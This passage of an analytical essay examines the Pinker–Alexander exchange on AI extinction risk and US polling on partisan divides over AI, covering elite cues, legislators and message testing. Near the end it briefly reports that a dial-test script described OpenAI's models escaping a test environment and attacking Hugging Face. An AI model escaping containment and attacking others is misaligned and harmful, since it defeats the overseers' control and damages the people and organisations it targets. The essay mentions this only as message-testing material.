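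Pinker suggested betting on predictions people can check rather than on how an audience votes. That would work for claims about what AI will be able to do by a certain date, but it would not settle whether AI will cause extinction, because no one would be alive to collect the winnings if it did. The experts in the adversarial collaboration also found no prediction due by 2030 that would greatly narrow the typical disagreement.

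Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agrees that stage debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, but says he had a different aim. He considers Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable, and wanted to read Pinker's words to him on stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence.

Holding a prominent person to account is a legitimate purpose for a public debate, though an audience vote cannot measure whether the debate achieved it. Writing can serve this purpose too. Alexander's letter cites Pinker's predictions about AI from 2019, 2022 and 2023, including his doubt that it would improve exponentially. Pinker could check those quotations before replying, whereas on stage he would have had a few seconds to remember the context. Readers could also follow the links.

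### What the letters changed

Both men made some concessions. Pinker apologised for any unintended offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and wrote that they agreed on almost everything. He also admitted underestimating what language models would be able to do and how recklessly companies would release them, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander felt bad about the pressure would-be hosts had put on Pinker. He accepts that AI progress will eventually level off, but sees no good reason to think it will stop at or below the human level.

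They did not settle their main disagreement, which is about intelligence. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can grow until a machine knows everything.

Alexander answers that his argument depends only on the common-sense claim that each generation of AI is more intelligent than the last and will at some point exceed humans. He adds that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and that researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He says the same of AI models, where those best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting. This is good evidence that skills improve together, but it does not by itself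 show how far a more intelligent system could get without slow experiments, a question also in dispute between the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor.

The disagreement dated back to at least 2022, when both men took part in email exchanges about the language model GPT-3. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in his blog post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker was more impressed by the model's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. Pinker has since changed his mind about what language models can do, though perhaps more because of the models' progress than because of any letter.

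In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) suggests that Alexander and Pinker are closer than they seemed in their exchange, since both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. This may overstate their agreement. Robbins also reports that Alexander sees only two acceptable futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours, and that he wants limits on computing power. Like the two sides of the joint essay, he and Pinker can agree on oversight and accountability without settling the most contentious measures.

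Writing slowed the quarrel but may not have made it kinder. It began in written posts on social media, where Alexander accused Pinker of promoting claims that people fear AI because they are male or live unconventional lives. Pinker denied attacking anyone personally, and said that calling a scenario preposterous does not insult the people who believe it. His first letter, six days after the challenge, was much warmer than the posts. In his reply ten days later, Alexander called Pinker's style reasonable and charitable but still accused him of dishonourable conduct.

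Pinker took another seven weeks to answer. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) calls Alexander a "blogger extraordinaire", but uses the taunt "Really? Really?" as the heading of its first part, followed by the passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI kills almost everybody with biological weapons. Pinker notes that the forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year and that their median dates were later, a qualification that a speaker looking for applause might have left out. Elsewhere in the letter, according to Robbins, he describes Alexander's estimates of the risk as "moods with decimal points" and concern about the suffering of machines as "depraved". The courtesy of September did not last, even though the two never met on a stage, where the exchange might have gone worse.

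At least one reader, Robbins, still treated the exchange of letters as a contest, awarding points throughout and putting Pinker ahead by two and a half to one. The satire's complaint is that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" without understanding what they disagree about. If so, some readers will have judged the writers' temperaments, as a debate audience might.

Readers of letters can also read only one side, while people in a debate hall hear both. Pinker wrote in the magazine Quillette and Alexander on his own blog. Each linked to the other, but Pinker's second letter takes 52 minutes to read, and people who already trust one writer may spend less time on the other.

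## Is the public dividing by party over AI, and are debates the cause?

In 2021, Republicans were clearly more worried about AI than Democrats, but by 2026 Democrats were more worried. Experts' arguments about extinction reached a wide public during those five years, so they may have contributed to the reversal. But control of the White House also changed, communities began to object to local data centres, and campaign groups began to spend money on AI.

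### How the parties swapped places

Each year, Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these figures for people who are more concerned, counting those who lean towards a party as its supporters:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
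| 2021 | 45% | 31% | 14, Republicans more concerned |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | 14, Republicans more concerned |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 13, Republicans more concerned |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | 9, Republicans more concerned |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 1, Democrats more concerned |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | 7, Democrats more concerned |

On this question, the gap between the parties in 2026 is half as wide as in 2021. But since 2024, Democrats' concern has risen by 10 points and Republicans' has fallen by 6. Chance could easily explain the one-point gap in 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults. It would rarely produce the seven-point gap in 2026 if that year's sample was of similar size.

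Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It did not change significantly among other Democrats and Republicans.

Americans' overall views on AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited, 36% were equally concerned and excited, and 10% were more excited. In 2026, the figures were 52%, 37% and 9%. If "more concerned" counts as 1, "equally" as 0 and "more excited" as −1, the standard deviation was 0.67 in 2023 and 0.66 in 2026, so opinions did not polarise on this measure. However, the earlier divide between the parties faded until 2025, and then a new one began to form in the opposite direction.

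Some of this could come from people switching parties, as in Fiorina's imaginary electorate. But people who switch are unlikely to divide neatly by their view of AI, so most of it probably comes from people changing their minds about AI.

A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, taken before the November 2026 midterm elections, found a wider gap on the pace of development. About three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Yet about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties differed more over other aims, with Republicans giving higher priority to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment.

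### Is extinction a partisan question?

People who tell Pew they are concerned about AI may be thinking of their jobs or their children's homework. Pollsters have to ask specifically about extinction to find out whether the parties disagree about it.

In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts asked whether AI would threaten the future of humanity. In a mid-September 2026 survey of 2,064 adults for Politico, the research firm Public First asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity and grouped respondents by their 2024 presidential vote, as The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports. In an October poll covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked how great the risk of human extinction was. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly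 likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026 by ideology instead of party.

| Poll | Belief | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% |
| Massachusetts, April 2025 | AI will threaten humanity's future | 60% | 53% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% |
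| Politico, September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant risk | 43% | 34% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

The left was more worried in every poll except the earliest and a Fox News poll from March 2026. In the Fox News poll, 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters, according to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*. Loss of control may alarm conservatives more than extinction does, or the difference may come from the wording, since a person can be very concerned about an outcome they consider unlikely.

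Only YouGov's two rows in the table form a trend, because the other rows come from differing questions. Between YouGov's two polls, liberals' worry rose by 19 points and conservatives' fell by 1, so nearly all of the new gap came from liberals. In Pew's series on AI in general, by contrast, views shifted at both ends of the political spectrum.

In the Politico poll, 17% of both Harris and Trump voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two groups differed more over whether to pause AI development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured.

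Eichen and colleagues found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans favoured strict regulation. They report that party had no significant effect on support once they adjusted for ideology, age, education and other characteristics. However, party and ideology overlap so much in the United States that adjusting for one can hide the influence of the other.

Many of these opinions may be loosely held. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

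### How leaders sort opinion

People with no strong opinion on a subject often look to politicians they trust for guidance. Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for the signal followers get from these politicians about which position belongs to their side.

On 14 September 2026, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also accused Democrats of promoting fears about AI and compared those fears to what he calls the global warming scam, as Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports. Earlier that month, Bernie Sanders proposed banning the development of superintelligence.

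*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes the design of an experiment in which Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) tested how party cues affect people's responses to arguments. Participants read a case for and a case against a policy, and the researchers varied whether each case was strong or weak. They also varied whether participants were told nothing about the parties, that the parties were mildly divided, or that they were far apart. When told the parties were far apart, people tended to follow their own party even if the other side had the better argument, and they felt more confident in their resulting opinions. If AI extinction risk becomes a party issue, listeners may therefore pay less attention to a debater's arguments than to which side the debater seems to be on.

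Leaders first have to disagree, though, and on AI they were slow to do so. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how disagreement developed among state legislators. In December 2021, they invited all 7,355 legislators to take a survey and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also followed AI bills in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado through hearings and votes between 2019 and 2022.

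In the survey, 65% of legislators preferred to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a party split: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue gets attached to.

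An Idaho bill dealt with software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and met objections. They then dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias and argued only for letting the public inspect it. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, legislators of both parties agreed in 2019 that employers must tell applicants when AI analyses their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring companies to report applicants' race.

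Jacobson and colleagues call the earlier kind of agreement a possible "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a light rule to head off a stricter one, while Democrats may accept it as a first step.

In their Colorado cases, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on party lines after testimony from industry and civil rights groups but no academics. Six academics testified on a 2022 bill restricting facial recognition, which won Republican votes. This fits the idea that experts can reduce partisan disagreement. But all six supported the bill, so the case does not show what happens when experts disagree publicly. The bills also differed in other ways, such as which industries opposed them.

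The study is also limited because only about 2% of legislators replied, the research ended before ChatGPT's release, and Jacobson and colleagues looked only at bills that became law. It explains how leaders come to take sides but doesn't show whether voters follow them. Still, it helps explain why Trump's comparison with climate change matters. Legislators cooperated most easily when they saw AI as a new problem, and his posts linked AI to one of the most partisan issues in America.

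Voters may also have reasons of their own to divide. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Public Opinion Quarterly, 2026), Borwein, Magistro and three colleagues analysed a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians on how AI would affect prices, product quality, wages and hiring, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to group people with similar patterns of answers. In *Mapping the Mindsets*, Magistro (2026) names the four groups: complementers, who expect AI to help workers; substituters, who expect it to replace them; sceptics, who doubt its promised effects; and people who are uncertain.

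Substituters were more likely to support automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration. The groups also voted differently. Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit existing divisions.

Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, goes further and suggests that voters tend to adopt their leaders' views when they apply old political ideas to a new technology. The survey can't establish that, because YouGov asked each person only once, in November 2023. Voters could have taken their beliefs from a party, or chosen a party because of what they already believed about work and business. The questions were also about the economy, not extinction.

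Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes over forecasts could become part of people's identity, but this too is untested. Wang (2026) has registered an experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, in which 600 to 800 people reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity, or neither before answering questions about AI policy. It may show whether identity changes people's answers, but it doesn't include party cues or debates.

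### Evidence from outside the United States

If party leaders cause the American gap, the gap should be smaller in countries whose parties have not taken opposing positions on AI. There is little evidence on this. *UK Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, describes views on AI as largely protective and broadly consistent across demographic groups. This fits the prediction, although Labour and Conservative voters could still disagree even if young and old people agree. In the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, left–right ideology did not shape preferences about AI rules.

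Canadian evidence gives some reason to doubt that voters simply copy politicians. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians with 5,510 of their constituents and finds that the two groups hold different beliefs about how AI affects firms, consumers and workers. However, local politicians are less visible than a president or prime minister, and many voters may not know what theirs think about AI.

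### Presidents, jobs, data centres and money

Pew's surveys are consistent with people worrying more about AI when the other party holds the White House. Republicans were more concerned in every survey under President Biden, and Democrats were more concerned in both surveys since Trump returned in January 2025. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2019 report that fits this pattern less well, because it found Democrats more supportive than Republicans of developing AI during Trump's first term. A president's party may affect views of AI only once the president has a prominent AI policy.

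Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. A Democrat could have become more worried about AI because she disliked Trump's AI policy, without taking a cue from any leader. Polls on concern cannot separate that reaction from party loyalty.

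AI companies' reputations have followed a similar course. The Washington Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's score in an annual Axios Harris poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's partisan gap in 2026 was 1 point. The administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, so Republicans had less reason to see the company as an ally. But the poll first included Anthropic in 2026, and its gap may always have been small.

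The change of president cannot explain everything, because Republicans' concern had already fallen by 4 points between 2023 and 2024. Trump's "hoax" posts explain none of the change in Pew's series, because the last survey, in June 2026, predates them.

The share of Democrats who expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share went from 70% to 68%. If job losses alone had caused the rise, Republicans should have become more worried too, unless the losses fell mainly on Democrats. It seems more likely that Democrats and Republicans interpreted the same economic news differently, or that Democrats who had turned against AI for other reasons came to expect worse from it.

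Data centres are unpopular in both parties. In the October poll, 81% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans opposed building one in their own community. The Verge, citing Data Center Watch, reports that opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects. Trump strongly supports the building programme, and so did 53% of his "MAGA" supporters, compared with 30% of all adults. This difference may reflect a party cue, but it could also arise because people who disagree with Trump are less likely to call themselves MAGA. Disagreement over data centres could widen the party gap on AI in general without changing anyone's belief about extinction.

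The effect of campaign money on public opinion is harder to assess. Trippenbach and colleagues point to political action committees set up to help elect legislators who avoid regulating AI. The Verge describes groups on both sides spending on the 2026 races, including that of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored an AI safety bill. If advertising had a large effect, opinion should have changed most where groups spent most. A national poll can show this only if it compares places with heavy and light spending.

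Several of these causes probably worked together. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in a December 2025 poll, worry about AI had risen over two years by 13 points among liberals, 13 among voters under 30 and 11 among independents. Independents have no party leader to follow, so something else must have caused at least some of the increase. By April 2026, 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable opinion of AI, while 53% of Republicans, the president's party, had a favourable one, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*.

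### Could expert debates have caused the gap?

None of these polls compares people who had heard experts argue with similar people who hadn't, so they cannot separate the effect of debates from the effects of elections, new products and other news.

Debates are unlikely to have had a large direct effect. Suppose that, on balance, a fifth of the Democrats who watch an expert debate become more concerned than excited. This is generous, since the share of the Harvard audience who put the risk at 40% or more rose by only 8 points. If 5% of Democrats had watched a debate, concern in the party would have risen by one point. To explain the whole 10-point rise since 2023, half of all Democrats would have had to watch one.

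The timing also doesn't fit well with debates causing a partisan divide. The pause letter, the statement on extinction and the Munk Debate all date from 2023. Between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, leaving the gap almost unchanged. ChatGPT was also new, so the rise can't be credited to experts, but whatever caused it affected both parties about equally.

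Coppock also found that people with opposing views moved in the same direction when experiments gave them the same information. Debates could have produced the pattern since 2023 only by alarming liberals, reassuring conservatives and leaving moderates in both parties unmoved. That might have happened if liberals and conservatives had listened to different speakers. Party cues are a simpler explanation, because each party's committed supporters follow politics closely and hear opposite messages from their leaders.

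Still, experts may have influenced opinion indirectly. Amodei published his essay on slowing down on a Saturday in September 2026, and Trump replied with his "hoax" posts the following Monday. A debate among experts can give politicians something to take sides on, and politicians reach many more people.

Polls might have captured the effect of those posts. Public First interviewed people from 13 to 15 September, so some answered the day before Trump posted and others the day after. Comparing the two groups would be a rough test, since different kinds of people may answer on different days. A better test would randomly assign people to read a warning about extinction with or without Trump's response, and compare the gap between the parties in the two groups.

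### Tests of messages without names, and with them

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 Americans to rate statements by public figures without being told who made them. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man. Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation did worst, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. Showing the names to a random half of the sample would have made it possible to measure how much each name affected the ratings.

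They also asked people whether a hypothetical congressional candidate's position on AI made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate, randomly varying the candidate's party and position. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republican leaders had twice tried to get Congress to block state AI laws, but Republicans nationally were roughly neutral on the idea, and those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed it. So voters don't automatically adopt their leaders' position. However, Toscano and Stone's institute had campaigned against blocking state laws, and people's answers about a hypothetical candidate may not predict how they vote.

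In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) names no sponsor, but it calls one script "pro-safety" and the other the "opposition" script, which suggests that the sponsor wanted regulation.

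The most successful message began with present concerns such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covered recent incidents and future catastrophe, and ended with specific rules. In the first round, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more willing to accept particular measures, such as an emergency "kill switch", than "more regulation" in general.

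The case for taking catastrophe seriously at first relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizeable persuasive effect but gives no figures.

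This suggests that the same warning may divide a debate audience less when it relies on something that has happened than when it relies on the authority of technology executives. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. With a few small groups and no comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from dropping the executives and how much from adding the attack. Giving a random half of the participants the Hugging Face story from Altman, and the other half the same story from an unnamed narrator, would separate the two.
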